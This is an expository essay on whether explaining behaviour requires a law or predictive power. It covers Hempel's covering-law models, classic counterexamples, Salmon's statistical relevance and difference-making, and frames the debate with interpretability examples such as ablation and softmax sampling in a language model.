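# Whether explaining an AI model's behaviour requires a law or the power to predict it

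## What do explanation, law and prediction mean, and why were they tied together?

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes an answer to a "why" question an explanation of an event, rather than a description of it or evidence that it happened. In the mid-twentieth century, many of them held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature. On that view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An astronomer can use the same derivation to predict an eclipse beforehand or explain it afterwards. The view later met serious objections, and the dispute now matters to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks, mainly from their internal workings.

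Suppose a user asks a language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, for the capital of Australia, and it outputs "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The user asks why. One engineer points to the log, which shows that the program has output "Sydney" about seven times in ten over the past month. That record is a sound basis for predicting next week's outputs, but it doesn't identify what causes them. A colleague replies that "Sydney" appeared near "Australia" in the training texts far more often than "Canberra" did, and that training has left a pattern of internal activity that raises the score of "Sydney" whenever a question mentions Australia. If she is right, she has explained why the program output "Sydney".

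Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) draws a distinction between two kinds of why-question that fits the two engineers. Someone asking the first kind accepts that an event happened and wants an explanation. Someone asking the second wants reasons to believe that it happened or will happen. A person who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, for example, may ask why because they want evidence for the forecast. Hempel held that anyone who can explain an event also has grounds for believing that it occurs, but he denied the converse. Measurements may give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field shifts during the day without explaining why it does.

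Hempel did, however, see a close tie between prediction and explanations that rest on laws, and he used an example from Galileo to illustrate it. Gunners knew from practice that a cannon fires furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo derived this fact from his laws of projectile motion, and a character in his dialogue remarks that understanding why it happens far outweighs learning it from the testimony of others, or even from repeated trials. Galileo also derived that shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which perhaps nobody had observed. The same reasoning explained the old fact and predicted the new one, and Hempel thought this was typical of science.

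### Explanation as derivation from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim gave the view its classic form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They call the sentence describing the event to be explained the explanandum, and the statements that account for it the explanans. On their view, an explanation is an argument with the explanans as its premises and the explanandum as its conclusion, and it must meet four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law, and the derivation must fail without it. The premises must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them. Finally, they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly confirm the premises, but then a correct explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in. They preferred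 to say that such an account had never been correct.

Hempel called this the deductive-nomological (DN) model. "Nomological" means roughly "lawful", and "model" here means a general pattern for explanations, not an AI model. He set it out as follows:

```
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ    particular facts
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ    general laws
─────────────
E                the event that needs explaining
```

The demand for an indispensable law excludes arguments such as "the soap bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore the soap bubbles first expanded". The argument is valid and its premise may be true, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation. The philosopher John Dewey had noticed these bubbles while washing up. They swelled out from under the rims of hot upturned tumblers as the cool air inside warmed and expanded, then stopped and shrank back as it cooled. Hempel argued that the gas laws connect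 the warming with the bubbles, and that without those laws the warming would be merely an earlier event.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a cleaner example, the position of Mars. The simplified version here treats the orbit as a circle. The particular facts are that the sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms; that Mars today is 228 million kilometres from the sun and moves at 24.1 kilometres per second, at right angles to the line between them; and that only the sun's gravity appreciably affects Mars's motion over the next 100 days. The laws are Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his law of gravitation, by which the sun pulls on Mars with a force of GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the sun and Mars, and r is the distance between them.

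Together the two laws give Mars an acceleration of GM/r² towards the sun, about 2.6 millimetres per second per second; the mass of Mars cancels out. A body moving in a circle at speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r, which has the same value here, so Mars stays on its circle. Its angular speed is v/r, or about 0.52 degrees a day, so in 100 days Mars will be about 52 degrees further round the sun. Without both laws, we could not deduce from these values where Mars will be.

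The true orbit is an ellipse that the other planets disturb slightly, so a working astronomer needs more premises and harder mathematics, but the pattern is the same. The assumption that nothing disturbs Mars is a claim about the coming 100 days, so the forecast rests on more than laws and the present state of things. Hempel pointed out that even the best astronomical forecasts need a premise of this sort, for instance that no unexpected comet will strike the planet.

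Laws can also need explaining. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, and Newton's theory explains why those laws are nearly true. It implies that the orbits deviate slightly from perfect ellipses, and it allows astronomers to calculate by how much.

### Laws and accidental truths

The DN model depends on the difference between a law and a statement that merely happens to be true of every case. Hempel's example of an accident is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". If that is true and Harry Smith sits on the board, it follows that he is bald, by an argument as valid as the one about Mars, but his seat on the board does not explain his baldness. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, together with the fact that the oxygen in a cylinder was heated under constant pressure, does explain why the oxygen expanded.

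Hempel adopted the philosopher Nelson Goodman's test for distinguishing laws from generalizations that merely happen to be true. A law supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. For example, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that a sample of oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it. But even if every member of a school board is bald, that doesn't support the claim that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had joined.

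The counterfactual test works well on examples, but it does not define a law, as Hempel admitted. Applying it requires already knowing which counterfactuals are true, and philosophers found counterfactuals no easier to analyse than laws. Other proposals were little better. Laws cannot be required to have many instances, because a law about double stars whose two members have exactly equal mass would still be a law if the universe held only one such pair, or none. Nor can laws be barred from mentioning particular things, since Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the earth.

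Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, part of his history of the debate, sharpened the difficulty by comparing two statements: no sphere of gold has a mass greater than 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. Suppose both are true. Both are fully general, and neither needs to mention a particular object. But only the uranium statement is a law, because a far smaller mass of uranium would set off a chain reaction, whereas nothing in physics prevents someone from casting the gold sphere. Salmon observed that being a law, supporting counterfactuals and marking out what is physically possible seem always to go together, and that each is hard to define except through the others. He called this "a tight little circle". The DN model therefore depended from the start on the notion of a law, which its proponents could illustrate with examples but not define.

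### Events that have only a probability

Many of the generalisations that scientists use state only how often one thing follows another. Hempel's example is a patient, John Jones, who has a severe streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin cures most such infections but not all of them, so no law allows a doctor to deduce the recovery. For cases like this Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical (IS) model. It keeps the law and the particular facts, and it replaces deduction with strong support:

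```
The probability of recovery, given infection and penicillin, is close to 1
Jones had the infection and took penicillin
═════════════  [makes practically certain]
Jones recovered
```

The double line shows that the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. Hempel accepted this. He noted that geneticists and physicists rely on such arguments all the time, and argued that denying they explain anything would take too narrow a view of science. But he counted such an argument as an explanation only if the probability was "fairly close to 1", though he thought any exact threshold, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

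Coin tosses illustrate the requirement. A fair coin lands heads with probability one half, so by Hempel's standard this statistical law cannot explain why a particular toss came up heads. If the tosses are independent, the same law gives a probability above 0.95 that 10,000 tosses will produce between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, so it can explain a total in that range.

Two statistical arguments with true premises can support contradictory conclusions, which two sound deductions can never do. Suppose that Jones's infection came from a strain that resists penicillin. Most patients with that strain do not recover, so a second argument of the same form, also with true premises, makes it practically certain that Jones stayed ill. Hempel therefore required an explanation to use the probability for the narrowest class to which current knowledge assigns the case. He called this the requirement of maximal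 specificity. If doctors know that the strain was resistant, they may not use the figure for streptococcal infections in general. They may omit details that do not affect the probability, just as a physicist explaining the decay of a radon sample may omit its temperature.

Hempel acknowledged that this remedy has a drawback. Whether a statistical argument explains Jones's recovery now depends on what people know at the time. A laboratory report on the strain can make an acceptable explanation unacceptable, although nothing about Jones or his illness has changed.

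### Expectation by law and the symmetry thesis

Both models rest on the same idea. Hempel wrote that a DN argument shows that, given the facts and the laws, the event "was to be expected", and in this sense lets people understand why it occurred. An IS argument shows only that the event was very likely. Salmon later called this idea "nomic expectability", which means expectability on the basis of laws. Two of the earlier examples don't meet this standard. The engineer's log makes "Sydney" expectable without citing any law, and the baldness of the school board, which makes Harry Smith's baldness expectable, is an accident rather than a law.

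If understanding an event means seeing that the laws gave reason to expect it, then explanation and prediction must be closely related. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) said they were, and held that the two differ only in a practical respect, whether the event is already known when someone produces the argument. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, again gave deductive explanation and deductive prediction the same structure. Philosophers often call it the covering-law model because a general law "covers" the particular case.

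Philosophers call this claim the symmetry thesis, or the thesis of structural identity. The first of its two halves is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel defended this half throughout his 1965 essay. He thought it almost trivially true of DN explanations, because anyone who knew the premises in time could have deduced that the event would happen. He also argued more generally, to cover statistical cases, that an acceptable answer to why something happened must give good reason to believe that it would happen. Otherwise, the questioner would still wonder why things had not gone the other way.

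Because of the words "in time", the thesis requires only that someone who had known the explanatory facts beforehand could have made the prediction, even if nobody was in fact able to make it. For example, an astronomer explains the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen and calcium in its atmosphere, and the lines may be the only evidence that those elements are there. In that case, nobody could have used the explanation to predict the lines. Hempel replied that somebody who had known the composition of the atmosphere beforehand could have done so.

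The other half is the claim that every adequate scientific prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel was much less sure of this and left the question open. A long list of past tosses may give a good basis for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand tosses of the same coin, but the list does not explain that share. On some theories of probability, the prediction implicitly relies on a statistical law about the coin, so a potential explanation is present, while on others the step from old tosses to new ones needs no law. Critics later attacked both halves, pointing to derivations that are valid and use laws but explain nothing, and to improbable events that seem to have perfectly good explanations.

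### Why empiricists liked the view

Hempel had philosophical reasons for preferring laws and predictions to talk of causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, he spent a semester in Vienna in 1929 with Rudolf Carnap, Moritz Schlick and Friedrich Waismann, who belonged to the circle of philosophers known for logical positivism. Logical positivists wanted every scientific claim to answer to observation, and causes fit awkwardly with that demand. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had argued that we see one event follow another but never see any necessity connecting them. Later empiricists saw "cause", "law", "possible" and "would have" as related and obscure notions, and thought that defining one by another was circular.

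The covering-law view promised a way out by replacing causes with regularities. Hempel argued that when people say a lighted cigarette set fire to a haystack, they imply that conditions held under which a cigarette dropped in hay is always followed by a fire. They can seldom list all of those conditions. He compared such an incomplete causal claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Identifying the conditions and laws behind the claim makes it more useful, just as narrowing down the location makes the note more useful. On this view, a causal explanation is a kind of DN explanation and contains only particular facts and general patterns. Some empiricists went further. Salmon quotes the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who held that laws differ from accidental truths in the roles they play in human thinking, not in what they describe.

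Tying explanation to prediction also gave empiricists a way to argue against explanations that merely sound satisfying. Some biologists of the period explained the development of living things by an "entelechy", or vital force. Hempel and Oppenheim objected that believers in entelechies had no laws governing them and no way to test claims about them. Physicists have both for gravitational fields, so those can be used in explanations even though they are invisible too. Hempel and Oppenheim were equally suspicious of explanations based on empathy. If a town's morale collapses after months of heavy bombing, everyone can understand why, but they could understand it just as easily if the townspeople became defiant instead. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that an account explains neither outcome if it fits both equally well and nobody could have used it to predict which would occur.

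By contrast, an explanation from laws can be tested. Evangelista Torricelli, a pupil of Galileo's, explained why lift pumps cannot raise water more than about 34 feet by supposing that the weight of the air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high. Torricelli found that it did. His account also implied that the column should shorten with altitude, and a few years later Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in central France, and saw the column shorten. Such successes help explain why Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation matters to science because of its potential predictive force. But the successes do not show that predictive force is what makes Torricelli's account an explanation. Torricelli also identified what holds the water up,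 and a philosopher less wary of causes might say that this is what makes his account an explanation.

### What there is to explain in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs on a large set of examples move closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and they determine what the network computes for any input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

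A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers with access to the weights can record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But there are so many activations, and a single one so seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, that interpretability researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers read as standing for something, such as the concept of Australia. It is often a direction in a space with one axis for each activation in a layer. The layer's activations together give a point in this space, and how far the point lies along the direction may track how strongly a text concerns Australia.

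Such a reading is a hypothesis, because a pattern may rise and fall with mentions of Australia and still contribute nothing to the output. To test it, researchers use an intervention, which changes one factor in the system and leaves the rest alone, except for whatever the change itself causes. The most common kind is ablation, in which they remove or neutralise part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many texts, and then run the network again. If the score of "Sydney" drops when they ablate the supposed Australia feature, they have evidence that the feature helps to produce the output. If the score does not change, either the feature plays no part or another part of the network has compensated for its loss. An account of a network is causally faithful to the degree that it names the parts that actually produce the behaviour, as shown by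 such interventions.

A model's past behaviour is a more reliable guide to how it will handle some inputs than others. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a network trained to recognise animals in daylight photographs might receive an image from a thermal camera. The weights determine the output for this image just as they do for any other, but good results on daylight photographs give little reason to expect that output to be correct.

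A language model adds an element of chance. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. T, the temperature, is a positive number that the user or engineer chooses. Suppose only three tokens are possible after the question about Australia, with logits of 4 for "Sydney", 3 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Melbourne". At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps and raises the probability of "Sydney" to about 0.88.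 Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

The program then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Most software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, so an engineer who has recorded the generator's starting value can usually reproduce it. A user who sees only the text does not have that value. Even when the question, weights, activations and logits are the same up to that point, one run may output "Sydney" and another "Canberra" because the draws differ.

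## Can a correct derivation from a law fail to explain?

An engineer with the model's weights, the question and the generator's starting value can work out in advance that the program will output "Sydney". Whether that would also explain the output depends partly on whether a sound derivation from a law always explains its conclusion. On the DN model it does, provided that the derivation needs the law. Few philosophers objected in the ten years after Hempel and Oppenheim published the model. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, dates the change to about 1958 and collects the counterexamples that have since become standard. Some derive a cause from its effect, some derive one effect of a common cause from another, and others cite something that has no bearing on the outcome.

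### Derivations that run backwards

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole, and it comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, gives it convenient numbers. A pole 100 feet high stands on level ground and casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, the shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, in which

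tan θ = h / s

Here h is the height of the pole, s is the length of the shadow and θ is the sun's elevation, in this case about 53.1 degrees. The tangent of that angle is 4/3.

Someone who knows the height of the pole and the elevation of the sun can deduce the length of the shadow: 100 ÷ 4/3 = 75 feet. The deduction meets every DN condition. Its premises are true and testable, and its conclusion follows from them but would not follow without the law about light. The deduction also seems to explain why the shadow is 75 feet long. But the height of the pole can be deduced in the same way from the length of the shadow and the elevation of the sun: 75 × 4/3 = 100 feet. This second deduction uses the same law and meets the same conditions, yet nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. Van Fraassen remarks that the shadow at most explains how a person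 came to know the height. A third deduction gives the elevation of the sun from the pole and the shadow, and it would be even stranger to say that this explains where the sun is.

Bromberger's original version used the Empire State Building. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, calculate its height from a point on Fifth Avenue 839.5 feet from the base. The line from there to the top rises at 60 degrees, so the building must be 1,454 feet high. As Bromberger said, any schoolchild could do this sum without having explained why the building is that high. Khalifa and colleagues add that the problem is general. Many physical laws are equations, and anyone who can solve an equation for one variable can usually solve it for the others.

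The pendulum is a case in point. For small swings, its period T (the time it takes to swing out and back) depends on its length l and on g, the acceleration of free fall:

T = 2π √(l / g)

A pendulum 100 centimetres long has a period of about two seconds when g is 9.81 metres per second per second. The same law, rearranged as l = gT² / 4π², gives a length of about 100 centimetres for a period of two seconds. People readily accept that the length explains the period, but they are much less ready to accept that the period explains the length.

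A derivation can also run backwards in time. Astronomers explain a total lunar eclipse by deducing it from the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon. In a much simplified version, the moon moves past the earth's shadow at a steady rate of about half a degree an hour. If the moon is 1.5 degrees short of the shadow's centre at 9 p.m., we can deduce that it will be at the centre at midnight. We can deduce the same from its being 1.5 degrees past the centre at 3 a.m. The full laws of motion work equally well in both directions. But Salmon observes that hardly anyone would accept that the moon's position at 3 a.m. explains an eclipse three hours earlier.

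### Why Hempel would not add a condition

One possible repair to Hempel's model of explanation is to require that the premises describe earlier events, or that they describe causes. Hempel considered both requirements in 1965 and adopted neither.

He used a pendulum to argue against requiring causes. The formula relates a pendulum's length to its period at the same time. He thought nobody would say that a length of 100 centimetres caused the pendulum to have a period of two seconds, yet the length seems to explain the period. If so, requiring causes would exclude some good explanations.

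Hempel used an example from optics to argue that the events cited in an explanation need not come before the event they explain. Fermat's principle states that light going from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pool, and a coin lies one metre below the surface and one metre to the side. Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water, so the quickest path runs further through air than the straight line does. It crosses the surface about 59 centimetres from the point directly below the lamp, instead of 50. We can deduce this crossing point from Fermat's principle, the two speeds and the fact that the light went from the lamp to the coin, even though the light reached the coin only after crossing the surface. Hempel still counted this as an explanation. He suspected that people object to such cases because they think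 earlier events "bring about" later ones, and he did not see what precise meaning anyone could give to that phrase.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the point where the light crossed the surface can be derived from earlier facts alone. The light left the lamp, one metre above the surface, at about 30.5 degrees from the vertical, so it reached the surface 59 centimetres along. Its later arrival at the coin identifies which of the lamp's many rays is meant. Once the ray is identified, its direction explains where it crossed.

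Still, Hempel was right that a rule against explaining earlier events by later ones would not solve the problem. It would exclude the backward derivation of the eclipse, but it would still allow us to derive a flagpole's height from its shadow or a pendulum's length from its period, because in each case the two exist at the same time.

He also asked why people treat the pendulum's length as explaining its period and not the reverse. He suggested that they may think they can change the length at will and so control the period, but cannot do the opposite. He replied that they can also change the period at will, by changing the length, and that in any one place neither can change without the other. Both points are true, but they do not show that the two quantities play the same role. The only way he mentions of changing the period is to change the length. And taking the pendulum to the moon,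 where gravity is about a sixth as strong, raises its period to nearly five seconds without changing its length. Later philosophers based a test for causes on interventions like this.

### Two effects of one cause

Suppose that a storm always follows a sharp fall in the reading of a working barometer. The reading fell sharply this morning, so a storm will come. The premises are true, the deduction needs the law, and the forecast is good. But the fall in the reading does not explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Requiring an explanation to cite something earlier than the event would not exclude this case, since the reading falls before the storm arrives.

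Hempel discussed a medical case with the same structure. Koplik spots, small whitish spots on the lining of the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. If the later symptoms always follow them, a doctor who sees the spots can deduce that the patient will have a high fever. But Hempel agreed that nobody would say the patient developed the fever because he had the spots.

He did not think this refuted the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He argued that people may hesitate to accept the deduction as an explanation because they doubt that the generalisation is a law. A local inoculation with a little measles virus might produce the spots without the full disease. Such cases would be very rare, so the spots would remain a reliable sign of measles, but there would be no law that the fever always follows them. The deduction would then fail the DN conditions, so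 it would not be a counterexample.

The same reply works for the barometer, since pumping air out of a sealed chamber with a barometer inside will make the reading fall even on a fine day. But it does not work for the flagpole, where nobody doubts the law about light. It also comes close to conceding the critics' point. To test whether the generalisation about the spots is a law, Hempel imagined producing the spots another way and asked whether the fever would still follow, which is also a good test of whether the spots cause the fever. Hempel kept causes out of his conditions for explanation, but he relied on something very like them to decide what counts as a law.

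Salmon also uses the tides, a less clear-cut example. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the moon. If the correlation is strict, they could have deduced the time of the next high tide from it, and the deduction would have met the DN conditions. Salmon holds that the sailors had no explanation, because they knew of no causal connection between the moon and the sea. But the moon, unlike the barometer, helps cause what is being predicted. The sailors were citing a cause without knowing that it was one, so one could also say that they had part of the explanation but could not recognise it.

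### Premises that have no bearing on the outcome

In Salmon's most famous example, a man has avoided becoming pregnant for a year. The proposed explanation is that he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and that no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the derivation needs the generalisation because the man's pill-taking alone implies nothing about pregnancy. It is hard to deny that the generalisation is a law. It has no exceptions, and it passes the test Hempel took from Goodman because it supports the claim that if the man's brother had taken the pills, he would not have become pregnant either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who denies that it is a law needs a principled reason, which the DN model does not supply.

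Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, traces a similar example to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. A magician hexes some table salt, and the salt dissolves when somebody puts it in water. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, because all table salt does. So the hex, the water and the generalisation together imply that this sample dissolved, but the hex played no part in dissolving it.

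Salmon allows that technical rules can exclude such cases. A rule could, for example, ban any law that contains an unnecessary condition. Since "No man becomes pregnant" is true, the law could not mention the pills. But a ban this simple would also exclude good explanations. An electrician could not say that a wire conducts because it is copper and all copper conducts, since all metals conduct.

Irrelevant premises cause more trouble when the law is statistical. Van Fraassen repeats another of Salmon's examples, in which a man takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so an argument from this law gives his recovery a high probability, as Hempel's inductive-statistical model requires. But if almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, the vitamin may have done nothing. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity,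 which stops people from leaving out relevant facts, still lets them include irrelevant ones.

### Statistical relevance

Salmon's remedy was to ask whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome, instead of asking whether the probability is high. Let A be a population, C a factor that some of its members have, and B an outcome. C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

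where the vertical bar means "given". Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero, and among men who take birth control pills it is also zero, so for men the pills are irrelevant. Now suppose that 500 women in a group of 1,000 take the pills and that 5 of them become pregnant in a year, against 400 of the other 500. The probability of pregnancy is 40.5 per cent for the whole group and 1 per cent for the women who take the pills. For women the pills are highly relevant.

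The result depends on the choice of population. Add 1,000 men to the group, 100 of whom take the pills. The probability of pregnancy is now about 20 per cent for all 2,000 people and about 0.8 per cent for the 600 who take the pills. In the mixed population pill-taking is relevant, and a careless statistician might cite it to explain why one of the men did not become pregnant. To avoid this mistake, the statistician has to separate the men from the women first. Philosophers call the underlying relation screening off. A factor D screens off C from B, within A, if

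P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

D screens off C from B when C makes no further difference to the probability of B once D is given, but D still makes a difference once C is given. For example, being male screens off pill-taking from pregnancy. The probability of pregnancy is zero for men whether or not they take the pills, but 0.8 per cent for pill-takers as a whole.

Screening off also deals with the barometer case, as long as the barometer sometimes gives a wrong reading. The following hypothetical record of 1,000 days at a weather station illustrates this.

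| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days followed by a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell sharply | Fell sharply | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Fell sharply | Did not | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Did not | Fell sharply | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Did not | Did not | 880 | 44 | 5% |

Storms followed 12.5 per cent of all the days, but 66 per cent of the 110 days on which the barometer reading fell, so the reading is relevant to storms. Given the air pressure, however, the reading makes no difference. When the pressure fell, a storm followed on 80 per cent of days whether or not the barometer registered the fall. But the pressure still makes a difference given the reading. Among the 110 days on which the reading fell, a storm followed 80 per cent of those on which the pressure had really fallen and 5 per cent of the rest. The pressure therefore screens off the reading from the storm, but not the other way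 round.

With a perfect barometer, the second and third rows would be empty. The reading and the pressure would always fall together, so no one could tell from the station's statistics which of them mattered. The original counterexample assumes a law without exceptions, so it is the kind of case in which statistics help least.

Salmon built a model of explanation on these ideas. In his model, an explanation divides a population into groups by every factor relevant to the outcome, gives the probability of the outcome in each group, and states which group the case being explained belongs to. In the penicillin example, treated patients without the resistant strain form one group and all other patients form another. An explanation of this kind is a body of relevant information and does not have to be an argument.

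What statistical relevance cannot do is tell a cause from its effect. From the definition of conditional probability it follows that

P(B | A and C) / P(B | A) = P(C | A and B) / P(C | A)

so if C is relevant to B, then B is relevant to C, and to exactly the same degree. In the table, a fall in the reading makes a storm about 5.3 times as probable, and a storm makes it 5.3 times as probable that the reading fell beforehand. In the same way, the height of a flagpole is relevant to the length of its shadow and the length of the shadow is relevant to the height.

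Adding a third factor does not always settle what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, on the standard assumptions linking causes to probabilities, two different causal structures lead to the same pattern of relevance. In one, the air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. In the other, the barometer affects the air pressure, which then affects the weather. The pressure screens off the reading from the storm in both structures, and the figures in the table fit either. People reject the second because of what they know about barometers, not because of the record of the 1,000 days.

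### Bromberger's "unless" laws

Bromberger wanted to keep the DN conditions and add to them, starting from when people ask why. He thought that if someone asks why a particular live oak keeps its leaves in winter, the right response is "All live oaks do!" This rejects the question instead of answering it, because the tree is not doing anything unusual. A why-question makes sense when a fact seems to depart from a general rule, and a correct answer gives the condition under which such departures occur.

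Bromberger called the laws that state these conditions abnormic laws. They contain the word "unless", as in "No rubber band is brittle unless it is very old or very cold". Without the "unless" clause, this becomes a false rule, "No rubber band is brittle". Suppose a rubber band is brittle because it is very old. Its age and the abnormic law together imply that it is brittle, while the false rule implies that it is not. Bromberger required every correct answer to a why-question to fit this pattern.

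The requirement excludes the irrelevant premises. The pills could explain why a man did not become pregnant only if every man who didn't take them became pregnant, which is false. Similarly, the hex cannot explain why the salt dissolved, because salt dissolves without a hex.

Bromberger also meant it to settle which of two quantities explains the other, and Salmon shows how it applies to the pendulum. In a given place, no simple pendulum has period p unless its string has length l, so the length can explain the period. The period could explain the length only if no pendulum had a string of length l unless it was swinging with period p. That condition fails, because a pendulum hanging still can have a string of that length.

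According to AcaWiki's *On Why Questions*, the philosopher Paul Teller published counterexamples to this analysis in 1974, and Salmon judged that Teller's critique defeated it even for the deductive explanations that Bromberger designed it to cover. The pendulum example by itself raises doubts. To deduce the period from the length, Bromberger needs every pendulum with a string of length l to have period p, but a pendulum hanging still does not. He can fix this by limiting the law to swinging pendulums. But then the reverse law is also true, since no swinging pendulum in that place has a string of length l unless its period is p. By his own rules, the period would then explain the length. His "unless" laws are therefore much better at excluding irrelevant facts than at determining which fact explains the other.

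### A shadow that explains a tower

Van Fraassen agreed that a flagpole's height normally explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, but he thought that the difference came from the interests of the people asking. On his account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Someone who asks a why-question wants to know why one thing happened instead of certain alternatives, and wants a particular kind of factor as the answer. The context determines both, so the same words can pose different questions. When a father asks his son why the porch light is on, he probably wants to hear that the family is expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb through it.

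If context decides which factors count, a change of context should sometimes reverse an asymmetry, and van Fraassen wrote a short story in which it does. A visitor to a French country house asks why a tower must cast such a long shadow towards the terrace. His host, a chevalier, replies that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The length of the shadow follows from that height, the position of the sun and the laws of light. A housemaid later tells the visitor that the tower marks the spot where the chevalier killed a maid he had loved. She says it had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

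In her version, the shadow does seem to explain the height. But Kitcher objects that it does so only by giving the visitor information about the builder's plans. A full explanation would derive the height from those plans, the fact that the builders carried them out and the fact that the tower has stood ever since. Van Fraassen partly concedes this when he says that the relevant factor in the story changes from one sort of cause to another, the second being a person's desires. The chevalier's wish for a shadow came before the tower and shaped it. So even if the housemaid is telling the truth, nobody can explain the height by deducing it from this evening's shadow and the angle of the sun, because that shadow played no part in shaping the tower.

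Kitcher and Salmon also objected that van Fraassen sets no limits on what can count as relevant. For any two truths, such as that copper conducts electricity and that Paris is in France, we can define a relation that holds only between them. If that relation settles what counts as relevant when someone asks why Paris is in France, the only correct answer is "Because copper conducts electricity". To exclude such questions, a theory has to say which relations are genuine, and the flagpole example had already shown how hard that is. Kitcher thinks van Fraassen's account is still useful for describing how the short answers people give in conversation relate to full explanations.

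### Difference-makers

Most writers on these cases draw a similar lesson, that a good explanation cites a difference-maker, meaning a factor whose change would have changed the outcome or its probability. If the flagpole had been 50 feet high, its shadow at the same hour would have been 37.5 feet long. But if the shadow had been shorter because the sun was higher, the pole would still have been 100 feet high. If someone had tampered with the barometer, the storm would still have come. Without the pills, the man still would not have become pregnant, and without the spell, the salt would still have dissolved. Salmon reads Bromberger's "unless" laws in the same way. He thinks they matter because they require an explanation to include information that makes a difference to the outcome.

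The usual version of this lesson is that an explanation must cite causes. As Salmon puts it, the flagpole's height causes the length of the shadow, not the other way around. Empiricists who distrusted both causes and counterfactuals would have found little help in either version.

Another objection, from Khalifa and colleagues, is that some explanations run in only one direction even though they involve no causes. At every moment, at least one pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature. To see why, suppose it is 30 degrees at one point and 20 degrees at the opposite point, so the first temperature minus the second is 10. If both points move along the equator in the same direction and at the same speed until they have changed places, the difference becomes minus 10. Temperature varies continuously from place to place, so the difference must have been zero somewhere along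 the way. The continuity of temperature explains why there is always such a pair, but the existence of the pair does not explain the continuity. Continuity makes a difference, since a temperature that could jump from one value to another might never be the same at two opposite points, but it is not an event or a force that brings the pair about. "Difference-maker" is therefore safer than "cause", although the theorem that completes the explanation is a truth of mathematics and could not have been otherwise.

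The counterexamples show that deriving an outcome from a law is not enough to explain it, but they leave open whether the derivation is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two responses. Some philosophers keep the derivation and look for what else an explanation needs. Kitcher, for instance, argues that good explanations also unify many different facts. Others conclude that Hempel was wrong to think that the point of an explanation is to make an outcome predictable.

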